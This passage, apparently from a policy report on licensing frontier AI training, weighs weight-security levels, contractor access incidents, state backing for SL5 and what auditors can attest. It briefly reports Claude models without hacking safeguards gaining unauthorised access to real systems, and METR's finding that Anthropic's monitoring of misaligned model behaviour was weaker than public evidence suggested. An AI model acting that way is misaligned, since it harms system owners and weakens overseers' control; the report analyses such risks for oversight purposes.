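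The licensing body could refuse to approve the site until the host's government agrees to send any demand for the weights through the body. This promise is useful against an overzealous prosecutor, but less so against an intelligence agency that wants the model. The applicant should therefore keep its encryption keys in its home country, so that the host has only encrypted checkpoints to hand over. This doesn't protect weights that the chips have already decrypted. If the applicant learned of an order in time, it could stop the run and refuse to release the keys again, so the matrix requires it to be ready to do both.

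Enforcement against the host has the same weakness. The applicant's government may have no power to fine the host, and the host's government may be slow to punish a large local employer, especially if one of that government's own agencies ordered the theft. The licensing body needs a sanction it can impose without either government, such as refusing to approve future training runs at the host's sites.

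### Contractors and the Mythos incident

Other companies also get access to a developer's models, including firms that label training data or test the models' abilities. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used this kind of access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared the model with a small group of business partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026).

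Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April, relying on an unnamed source, screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary of the report, members of a private online forum got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Fortune (2026) added that the group reportedly guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. The group had reportedly used the model since then, though not for cyberattacks.

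Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an analysis of security at frontier companies, calls the episode a reported breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's statement.

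Anthropic gave more detail about what may be the same incident in an August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An outside tip in April led Anthropic to discover that a handful of people working for data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an *API key*, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They had used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company found that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

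The month, the model and the use of contractors all match Bloomberg's account, but The Next Web doesn't connect the two. Anthropic has confirmed that contractors used a restricted model without permission. That is a serious failure of access control, but it differs from a theft of weights because Anthropic could cut off the contractors' access, leaving them with no copy of the model to run.

The same risk report described a much larger gap. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had some 133 million exchanges with Claude models while the biological filters were off. The vendors vetted these people, but many vendors' screening was too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.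 The Next Web noted that Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February report.

An applicant could make a similar mistake in good faith. Its list of 300 people with access to the weights could be accurate and still omit thousands of contractors who can use the model without its safeguards. The reviewer should ask for a separate list of these contractors, showing who vetted them, what they can do and when their access ends. Hurel and colleagues count access that outlasts its purpose as a separate risk from stolen credentials and accidental exposure.

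Contractors' computer systems need checking too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced three incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. Claude models running without safeguards against hacking reached the internet from it and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way. A licensing body could make such requirements a condition of approval and hold the applicant responsible for enforcing them, since the applicant chooses the contractors and can cut off their access.

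## Whether only state-backed projects could meet the top level

The matrix divides security duties between the applicant and its host. At SL5, the level meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the strongest states, the two companies may be unable to perform some of these duties. For example, neither can search intelligence files on a job candidate or learn from secret sources which supplier a foreign agency has penetrated. A licensing body that required SL5 might therefore limit frontier training to governments and the companies they agreed to help.

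### How far companies are from stopping a state

RAND judged in a 2024 study that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Blockchain News reported that Anthropic cited that judgement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In a risk report the same month, Anthropic wrote that state attackers with abilities such as new chains of zero-days "remain out of scope for ASL-3", its security standard. It said that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

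Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept that limit. In it, Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar, according to a security blogger's reading of the document (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same account and relays press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3.

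The statement is good evidence about Anthropic, which knows its own defences and has little reason to advertise their limits. It is weaker evidence about competitors, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect. Anthropic also has an interest in making it, having argued that no developer should be expected to reach SL5 alone. RAND's experts thought that even a state's standard operations had a good chance of drawing on a large supply of zero-days, so a company that excludes such attackers hasn't reached SL4 either.

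According to rud.is, the August report expected the problem to get harder because Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, models are improving faster than defences, and stealing weights becomes comparatively more attractive as companies make it harder to distil a model or use it anonymously. A licensing body would add to the incentive to steal weights, because every condition it placed on legitimate use would make an unrestricted copy more valuable.

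The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes "Model 2", an existing Anthropic model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company intends to use only internally. Model 2 has the same ASL-3 protection as Anthropic's other advanced models, even though a model with no outside customers is the easiest kind to put on an isolated network.

### What a company cannot do alone

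Vetting is the clearest gap between private and state-backed projects. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls private vetting "inherently limited", even though its five vetting levels imitate a government clearance as closely as seemed feasible. A private investigator can confirm where a candidate studied, but an intelligence agency may also know that her former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service.

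Agencies also know things about attacks that companies don't. A company can study published attacks and hire people to invent new ones, but an OC5 operation uses techniques years ahead of public knowledge. If an agency has seen one of those techniques used elsewhere, its warning could protect a company more than another layer of defence would. The agency may refuse to give that warning because doing so could reveal how it learned of the technique.

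Cryptography is a weaker reason to think that only state-backed projects could meet the top level. For links between sites, the standard requires encryption devices validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a public US standard. The NSA certifies a separate class of equipment, called Type 1, for protecting classified information, and a private company can't simply buy it. The task force's *Open Questions* says it is unresolved whether the public standard is good enough against the strongest states. An applicant could mostly avoid the issue by keeping the whole protected network in one building, but its researchers would then have to work there.

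Even with armed guards, a company also can't defend a building against soldiers, and it can't threaten a foreign state with retaliation. State backing might deter some attacks that no private defence would stop.

### Help without ownership

Closing these gaps does not require a government to own the project. The standard suggests three ways to get official help with vetting: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements and new legal powers. American defence contractors have worked under classified contracts for decades. A company owned by private shareholders can design a military aircraft in a building the government has approved, with staff the government has cleared.

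Nuclear power may be a closer precedent, because there the checks are a condition of the licence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that screening AI staff may require changes to employment law and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The commission requires plant operators, many of them private, to investigate workers before giving them unescorted access. The checks include FBI criminal records, so private operators can use government files without becoming government bodies.

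Private firms are also familiar with the technical starting point. The *SL5 Control Catalog* begins from Impact Level 6, the US defence department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret data. Amazon's government clouds already run Claude for cleared users, but these clouds are a limited precedent because they serve finished models, and nobody has shown that a frontier training run would work under the same restrictions. In February 2026 the best model available on them was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic was already selling the more capable Opus 4.6 elsewhere.

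SL5 seems to require a state's consent, but probably not state ownership. For a company that can't get that consent, the difference may matter little. American contractors can't obtain security clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has clearance, must sponsor them because it needs their work. A developer with no such sponsor, or one whose government dislikes it, could meet every requirement within its control and still fail. The government could also withdraw its help halfway through a training run.

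The hypothetical applicant would need two governments to vet the people involved. Its own government could vet its 300 people, but the host's technicians live in another member state, whose agencies hold the relevant files. If a quarter of the 300 were foreign nationals and the clearance programme accepted only citizens, the applicant would lose 75 people before training began. It might replace most of them in time, but perhaps not the few who understand the training system best.

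A government agency that vets the staff, supplies the encryption devices and inspects the building would also be unusually well placed to steal the weights. Other members of the licensing scheme would want to know whether SL5 protected the model from that agency as well as from its rivals. A reviewer couldn't honestly say that it did, and would have to report that the site can resist top-priority operations by any state except those that helped to secure it.

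### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo proposes that the US government spend two to three years making SL5 possible. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work across the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. It has five parts:

- Software: the NSA would share methods for finding flaws in AI companies' code, which can run to billions of lines. DARPA, the defence research agency, would develop tools to rewrite or formally verify the most important parts.
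- Hardware: agencies would help chipmakers use anti-tampering technology, some of which the government has kept to itself. The commerce department would map suppliers and shipping routes, and the government might stockpile critical components.
- People: security agencies would design faster screening for AI staff and set up channels for employees to report threats or suspicious approaches.
- Facilities: officials would study what an SL5 data centre needs, build small pilot sites for inference and then build full-scale ones.
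- Operations: the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and physical break-ins. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats.

The first, second, third and fifth parts offer services to companies that remain private, but Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale sites and partners to run them, as at the energy department's national laboratories. He argues, plausibly, that private firms are unlikely to build such a site without government support. But the government could provide that support without owning the site, by subsidising construction or guaranteeing to rent part of the space.

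Nevo doubts that the market will produce this security by itself, partly because a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. A licence that applied the same requirement to every company would largely remove that obstacle. But a company would still bear only part of the harm from a theft, so it would have an incentive to do the least a reviewer would accept.

### Money and lost time

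Nevo estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, but he doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of chips, power and buildings, which could reach that total in an ordinary frontier data centre. For example, if an SL5 site cost $30 billion and an ordinary site with the same computing power cost $25 billion, security would add 20%, which a large company might accept. If the ordinary site cost $10 billion, security would triple the cost. Nevo's estimate is consistent with both cases, so a licensing body can't use it to work out what an SL5 requirement would cost an applicant.

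He also doesn't estimate how much SL5 would slow research, although the delay may cost a company more than the building. Isolation, signed code and two-person approval add waiting time. If they reduced a team's output by 20%, a year's work would take 15 months. AI agents that write and test code inside the isolated network might make up some of the loss, but that would depend on how quickly people could review their work.

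Nevo proposes building the capacity for SL5 without activating its restrictions. He calls this *optionality* and says that it does not by itself slow AI progress. That is mostly true of research speed, because engineers can work as before until the restrictions take effect. But a company still has to pay for a shielded building and specially designed chips, whether or not it uses them at SL5.

The SL5 Task Force has adopted the same idea. The March standard is meant to let companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months. Both figures apply only if the slow work is already finished. A company that had ignored the standard until 2028 could not reach SL5 six months later, because it would have no suitable building or chips.

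Even six months is a long interruption, because at the past rate of algorithmic progress, a competitor could train an equivalent model with about 40% less computing by the end of it. A company would be reluctant to activate SL5 unless its competitors did too, and might keep delaying. A licence could specify in advance which test result requires activation.

SL5 may arrive too late in any case. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks it will probably come after AI can automate AI research, unless companies and governments change course. The standard was written mainly with that capability in mind.

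### Who would be shut out

Fixed security costs would hurt smaller firms most. If SL5 added $2 billion to every project regardless of size, a $20 billion project would cost 10% more, while a $1 billion project would cost three times as much. Smaller firms could share a certified site, but its owner would decide whom to admit and what to charge. A licensing body could limit this burden by requiring SL5 only for models whose predicted abilities justify it, so that a start-up training a modest model to read X-rays, for example, wouldn't need a shielded room.

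Universities rarely train frontier models, so an SL5 rule would stop few of their projects, but they could lose the ability to study such models, which often requires access to the weights. Visiting researchers might submit experiments for staff at a secure site to run, as they do with the instruments at a national laboratory. That would be adequate for some research but would hinder much of it, especially research by foreign doctoral students who couldn't pass the vetting.

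Most countries already lack the chips to train a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's measured AI computing and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. An SL5 rule would make little immediate difference to countries without enough chips. It would newly disadvantage countries that have enough chips but lack a security service that could protect a frontier model. They would have to ask a stronger state for help, and that state might also be the one most likely to steal the model.

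Open-weight developers have reason to object to SL5 because they intend to publish the weights it is meant to protect. Once they do, they lose control of them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Paying billions to keep the weights secret until their release date would make no sense if the release were certain.

The release of a model's weights shouldn't be certain before anyone has tested the model. If tests find that the model could help someone design a new biological weapon, the developer needs to be able to cancel the release. Theft could remove that option, so the weights need to be secure before release. The developer also needs to prevent tampering, because if an attacker planted a hidden fault in the weights, everyone who downloaded them would get it.

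The licensing body should therefore decide what it would allow the developer to publish before it sets the security level. If the predicted model would be safe to publish, the developer needs protection against tampering and only moderate protection against theft. If it wouldn't, the licensing body should treat the project as closed, whatever the developer prefers. This would still affect members unevenly. China has embraced open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It might see an SL5 rule as a way for American companies to restrain its industry.

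Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised channels unless they have a governed alternative. Open-weight models are one of the main ways countries without large data centres can run and adapt advanced AI themselves. He cites an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a quarter of what the hypothetical applicant would use. Evasion therefore happens, but the case doesn't show that smugglers could supply a secret frontier run. His argument is stronger when applied to using models than to training them. A body that stops the publication of capable models should offer poorer countries some other access to them.

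### Concentrated power and stolen models

A rule that only a few state-backed projects can satisfy would concentrate control of the most capable models. Those projects would work in secret, with government-approved staff. A government could use such a model against its domestic opponents or its neighbours, and outsiders might never find out. Better security would not prevent such misuse. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which address theft but not concentration of power.

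Weaker security would get the model to universities, small firms and poorer countries only if a thief shared it. The extra protection of SL5 over SL4 is meant to stop only OC5 operations, which a handful of institutions can mount, so a theft that SL4 failed to prevent would give the model to one of the world's strongest intelligence services. A rival state that had the model might restrain the first state, or the two might start a race in which both cut corners on safety.

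The comparison changes if stolen weights spread further. If the thief guards its copy badly, a criminal group could steal it in turn. One successful OC5 operation would then make the model available to anyone, without licence conditions. For a model that could help design a new biological weapon, this seems worse than concentration, because the number of people able to misuse it could grow from a few hundred to many thousands and couldn't be reduced again.

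For a model whose main danger is political or military advantage, the balance is less clear. The licensing body would need separate protections against the licence holder and its government: logs of use that the body can inspect, a way for staff to report abuse, and more than one licensed project. Licensing more projects conflicts with security, because each one is another target. If each of three sites had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14%. The body might reasonably accept that increase to avoid a monopoly, but not the roughly 40% chance with ten sites.

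### Four possible rules

A licensing body that began work in December 2026 could adopt any of these rules:

| Rule | Immediate effect | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Demand SL5 now | No credible applicant qualifies | New frontier models, and their benefits, until at least 2028 |
| Demand SL4 now and SL5 by a fixed date | Few applicants qualify, if any | Protection against top-priority state operations until that date |
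| Raise the level with capability | Some applicants can start at SL3 | Certainty for applicants, and protection when a forecast is too low |
| Train only in a shared multinational facility | No training until members build it | Secrecy between members, and independence for developers |

Requiring SL5 now would in effect impose a moratorium. Some people want one, and a licensing body may have good reasons to impose it, but the body should then do so openly and set terms for ending it. Presenting a moratorium as a security standard would also encourage applicants to exaggerate their defences and reviewers to accept the exaggerated claims.

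Requiring SL4 with a dated path to SL5 is easier to defend, because the work for SL5 has to start years ahead. A final deadline alone would achieve little, since companies could spend two years preparing to argue for an extension, and a body that had approved their runs would find it hard to shut them all down at once. Intermediate deadlines would help. For example, a company could be required to have a signed chip order by one date and a finished building design by another, and be refused a new licence if it missed either. Even the SL4 requirement would be demanding, since the leading companies don't appear to have reached that level.

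A shared facility would give smaller members a stake and spread the cost of guards, shielding and vetting. But members would place their own nationals inside it, and some of those nationals might work for intelligence services. Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created in the early 1970s, lost centrifuge designs to A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors. He took the designs home to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons. Urenco's founders were allies, whereas a training site that included both the United States and China would start with much less trust. The host country could also seize the site.

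Raising the required security level with capability is the best of the four options, provided the body also adopts the deadlines from the dated path. It requires SL5 only for models that might attract an OC5 operation, so it excludes fewer developers and leaves time to build SL5 training sites. Its weakness is that an applicant would have to stop, perhaps for years, if its model turned out to need SL5 and no such site existed.

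Nevo's idea for pilot sites could make that stop safer. He wants them to serve partly as emergency refuges for models that turn out after training to need the highest protection. Members could build one such refuge together, as a shared SL5 version of the applicant's offline store. They could finish it much sooner than a shared training site because it would need few chips and staff. If the applicant kept its encryption keys on its own premises, a spy inside the refuge couldn't read the files.

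## What an independent auditor's statement can establish

If the required security level rises with a model's abilities, the licensing body has to know which level an applicant has reached. Its staff can't check every account and door lock, so it will probably rely partly on an *auditor's attestation*, a signed statement from an independent security auditor that the applicant met stated requirements at a stated time. Technology companies already buy similar statements to reassure customers, but these are less useful to a licensing body because they don't usually specify which attackers the defences should stop.

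### How an audit works

Suppose the applicant asks an auditor to check its two-person rule for access to the weights. The new model doesn't exist yet, so the auditor looks at how the rule works for the current one.

The auditor and the applicant first agree on the audit's scope, which is the systems, buildings, requirements and period it will cover. They might choose the storage servers at one site from January to June. The auditor then collects documents, including the written rule, a network diagram and the list of people who can approve access. Next, the auditor interviews staff, and might ask an engineer and a night-shift supervisor separately how they last opened the weights. If their accounts differ, practice has probably drifted from the written rule.

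Checking every event by hand would take too long, so auditors use samples. If the logs show 1,200 approvals in six months, the auditor might pick 25 and confirm that each came from two different people before access began. The auditor should take the list directly from the logging system, since a manager who prepared it could leave out awkward cases. The auditor can also test the rule by asking an employee to try to open the file with only one approval.

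The auditor records each *exception*, a case where the control failed, and asks the applicant to explain it. For example, if one person approved a request twice through two accounts, the auditor has to judge whether that was an isolated lapse or a sign that the rule doesn't work. The auditor then signs an opinion, which may be clean, qualified or adverse.

Sampling is much better at detecting frequent violations than a single theft. If 5% of the approvals broke the rule, a sample of 25 would have a 72% chance of including at least one violation. If the only violation among 1,200 approvals was a theft, the chance of sampling it would be about 2%. A short program could check all 1,200, and the reviewer should expect a full check wherever the records are electronic. The program would still miss any access that was never logged.

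### Existence, operation and resistance

An auditor's signature could support any of three claims about a control such as the limit on outgoing data:

- *Existence*: on 1 March, a device at the enclave's boundary limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second.
- *Operation*: from 1 March to 31 August, the limit covered every cable and nobody raised it.
- *Resistance*: a state agency running an OC4 operation would probably fail to steal the weights.

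An auditor can establish that the device exists by inspecting it, and that it operated during the six months by checking its settings and logs for that period. Whether the weights would withstand an attack depends on every other route to them, and on facts that the applicant's records don't contain, such as which unknown software flaws the agency has collected. Six months without a failure may only mean that no capable attacker tried.

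The reviewer will often receive a SOC 2 report, which follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its own system and controls, and an accounting firm judges them against published criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, which supports a claim that the controls exist. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months, and lists the firm's tests and any exceptions it found. The firm doesn't test the controls against a stated grade of attacker for either type. A SOC 2 report can also leave out a supplier's controls, so the applicant's report might exclude the host's building, where the weights will be.

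ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security. The company assesses its risks, decides which to accept, chooses controls for the others and reviews the results. An outside body checks this process and issues a certificate that lasts three years, with shorter checks during that time. A company could decide that stopping a foreign intelligence agency costs too much, record that decision and keep its certificate. The auditors check only a sample of the controls, so the certificate gives limited support to a claim that the controls exist and operate, and none to a claim that they would resist an attack.

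An auditor's statement is useful for routine matters. If a Type 2 report shows that the applicant promptly closed the accounts of departing staff, the reviewer needn't check this again. But a newly built enclave has no history to audit. A reviewer deciding before training will have evidence only that the enclave's security controls exist, unless the applicant first runs it for a few months with a dummy file in place of the weights.

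### What RAND found in other industries

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American schemes that make private organisations follow security standards. The text mentions seven schemes, but one table lists eight. The schemes cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, other sensitive defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards.

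Self-certification doesn't work well. The US defence department initially let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found missing multifactor login and poor protection of sensitive information. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors. The health department also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of its patient-data rules. When it began auditing a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

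Independent checks can also fail. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to issue payment-card certificates found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses had sometimes received certificates. FedRAMP processed applications so slowly that some agencies used uncertified cloud services. Officials responsible for chemical plants did not update their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

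The health department also had too few investigators. Their number fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point reaching 60 for more than a million organisations. A licensing body that oversaw ten developers would have an easier job, since 60 investigators would give it six per developer, although they would need much rarer skills.

Some regulators use their inspectors more selectively. Nuclear operators must report performance figures and security events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sends inspectors where problems recur or could do most harm. The regulators in the study also tended to ask for repairs before imposing penalties. However, Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the organisations were, so they couldn't say which scheme gave the best protection. Their evidence is mostly about compliance, so it is stronger support for claims that security controls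 exist and operate than for claims that they would resist an attack.

They then sketched three schemes for AI developers:

| Scheme | Who takes part | Main checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI, a government regulator | Developers of high-risk models, by law | Audits, inspections, government penetration tests, whistleblower reports | Halting training or deployment |
| SecureAI, part of federal purchasing | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Loss of permission to supply agencies |
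| FASSO, an industry consortium | Developers that volunteer | Outside audits, vulnerability scans | Loss of certification, with publicity |

The researchers rated the likely security as high for SAFE-AI, medium for SecureAI and medium-low for FASSO. These ratings are judgements, because none of the schemes exists.

Of the three, SAFE-AI is the closest to a training licence and the only one with government penetration tests. In these tests, staff from the NSA or CISA, which already offer free tests to defence contractors, would simulate attacks on the model and the systems around it to find weaknesses. Inspectors would also visit sites, interview staff and compare what they saw with the security plan.

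A developer that failed an audit would get a list of repairs with deadlines, such as 30 days for critical faults and 90 for moderate ones. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million for each further day. The 30-day deadline is too long for some faults, since an attacker could copy out the whole model in 23 days even if transfers were limited to 1 megabyte per second. The licensing body therefore needs the power to stop a run on the day an auditor finds such a fault.

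### Money, checklists and scope

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. The problem would be worse with frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. A specialist firm that earned its income equally from four developers would lose a quarter of it if one left.

The licensing body could choose the auditor itself and pay from a levy on all applicants. It would then need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one, and a newly assigned firm would take longer to understand the applicant's systems. The body should also forbid auditors from certifying measures they recommended. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors often help organisations close security gaps. This help is useful, but an auditor who designed a fix has a reason to find that it works. Using a separate adviser would avoid this conflict, but it means paying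 two firms to learn the same network.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers another way to avoid relying on assessors paid by developers. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, help assess which models have advanced hacking abilities. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on developers for income, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The paper also proposes that different people set the standard and check whether a model meets it. Both ideas would suit a security audit run by one country. An international body would find the first harder to adopt, since other members might not regard a centre funded by the US defence department as independent.

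Paying auditors differently won't stop them from relying on checklists. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing it makes them secure. The licensing body could reserve a fifth of each audit for an open-ended search for ways to steal the weights. The auditor would describe the cheapest way they found and explain what would stop it, though this description would also be useful to a thief. Two competent auditors might reach different answers, so an applicant refused on this basis should be able to ask for a second opinion.

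A company can also limit the audit to its best-secured systems. It might include the main storage servers and leave out an old test cluster that holds the same weights. Sometimes the omission is innocent, as when Anthropic failed to consider its contractors' platforms a source of risk. Regulators can make the same mistake. In 2024 the US health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic records.

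The scope of the audit should start from the weights and include every system that can hold a copy, read one or change the controls around one, whoever owns it. The licensing body would have to approve any exclusion. This makes the audit longer and requires the host's cooperation, which may be hard to get if the same administrators and equipment serve other customers. If the host is already certified, the auditor could save some work by relying on that certification for the controls it covers.

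### Imitating a state attacker

Few private auditors can imitate a state agency. A year-long OC4 operation with 100 people takes 5,200 person-weeks. Five auditors working for six weeks would put in 30, less than 1% of that, and would spend much of that time reading documents. They would also lack the agency's legal powers, stock of zero-days and freedom to bribe people.

RAND's SAFE-AI proposes using government testers, which would narrow the gap. But skilled testers are scarce, and their agency would learn how to attack the applicant. The host is also in another member state, whose government may not want a foreign intelligence agency probing the building. A private firm could hire former government hackers, but their knowledge would become outdated, and secrecy laws might prevent them from using some of it.

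A cheaper remedy is to let auditors attest only to what their evidence supports. A private firm could attest that security controls exist and operate, and give a reasoned opinion on whether they would resist an attack, without certifying that they would. The reviewer would then need other evidence of resistance, such as the results of red-team exercises, which are authorised attacks on the defences. This leaves the hardest judgement to the licensing body, but it has to make the decision anyway.

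### METR's access to confidential evidence

Auditors also need to see material that a company won't publish. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic offer a precedent, although they cover model behaviour and the automation of research, not weight theft.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used the internal version of Anthropic's August report to examine the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic argued, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an auditor given only the public version would probably have rated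 it more highly.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions after receiving the company's comments. A licence shouldn't give an applicant the power to block or cut a review, because the people judging the application can't tell whether a critical report exists if they never receive it.

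The public and private versions also show how an accurate sentence can mislead. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. An applicant could mislead about its security in the same way by reporting that it met SL4 without saying that it barely did.

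METR had better access for that assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed information.

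Those terms would suit the public version of a security attestation, but the reviewer needs more, including the full evidence or at least supervised access to it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, which let the evaluators judge whether the redactions changed the meaning. Confidential access didn't stop METR (2026) from publishing a finding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR released its original and updated reviews together, with an account of the differences. A licensing body should likewise ask for an auditor's drafts, which would show whether a serious finding disappeared after the applicant complained.

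Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

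METR has published adverse findings, so the criticism of its authority is stronger than the criticism of its honesty. Anthropic has since offered it better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes an arrangement announced on 15 October that gives six METR staff nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team and gives the company no veto over publication of their analysis. Anthropic still grants this access voluntarily. A licensing body could make access a condition of the licence and stop the training run if the applicant withdrew it. It could also hold auditors to the rules on personal ties that accountants follow, though in such a small field this would exclude some of the best-qualified people.

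Auditors' access is also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. A security auditor usually doesn't need the weights, because they can test the controls protecting the weights without taking a copy.

### An attestation for the applicant

An auditor can verify a claim only if it is specific enough to be shown false. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that outsiders could cleanly check. Claims about weight security are easier to make precise, at least when they are about whether security controls exist and operate.

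Suppose the applicant builds its enclave, rehearses for three months with a 2-terabyte dummy file and plans to start a four-month run in September 2027. A useful attestation might contain these entries:

| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Level claimed | SL4 for the weights, with the exceptions below; algorithmic secrets not covered |
| Attacker assumed | Up to five OC4 operations in a year, with help from one employee of the applicant or host; OC5 operations and legal orders from the host's government excluded |
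| Sites covered | The host's building, the offline store, every backup location and the offices where staff approve access |
| Evidence of existence | Inspection of the enclave and every outgoing cable in July 2027 |
| Evidence of operation | Rehearsal from May to July 2027; software checked every access approval |
| Opinion on resistance | A reasoned judgement, with the cheapest route to theft that the auditor found and the results of separate attack tests |
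| Exceptions | Chips not proven against physical attack; shielding incomplete; one former employee's account open for nine days |
| Limits on the audit | Documents or interviews refused, and who chose and paid the auditor |
| Expiry date | 15 February 2028 |
| Events that void it | A new site or cable, a higher outbound limit, a change of host, an intrusion into the enclave, or a test result that raises the required level |

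The reviewer should read the exceptions first. A commercial building with ordinary chips is unlikely to meet SL4 in every respect, so a report without exceptions would suggest a lenient auditor or a narrow scope. Some exceptions, such as an account left open, are easy to fix, but the chips' weakness would last for the whole training run.

The statement expires a few weeks after the run is due to finish. The applicant will then want to serve customers, which changes the traffic leaving the enclave and requires a new audit. The applicant and the host should each have to report any event that voids the statement within a day, because the auditor will have left and may not hear of it otherwise.

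Firmware updates need a different rule, because engineers would have a reason to delay urgent security fixes if every update voided the attestation. The attestation could remain valid after an update that the applicant had tested and approved, provided the auditor checked the update within three days. An unapproved update would suspend the attestation until the auditor had examined the affected machines.

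## Judging security by results without seeing the design

An auditor can confirm that the applicant's security controls exist and operate, but can only offer an opinion on whether they would resist an attack. For better evidence, a reviewer could look at how often testers stole a dummy file, how soon staff noticed them, and how far real intruders have got. This is *outcome evidence*, which describes how a defence performed rather than how it is built.

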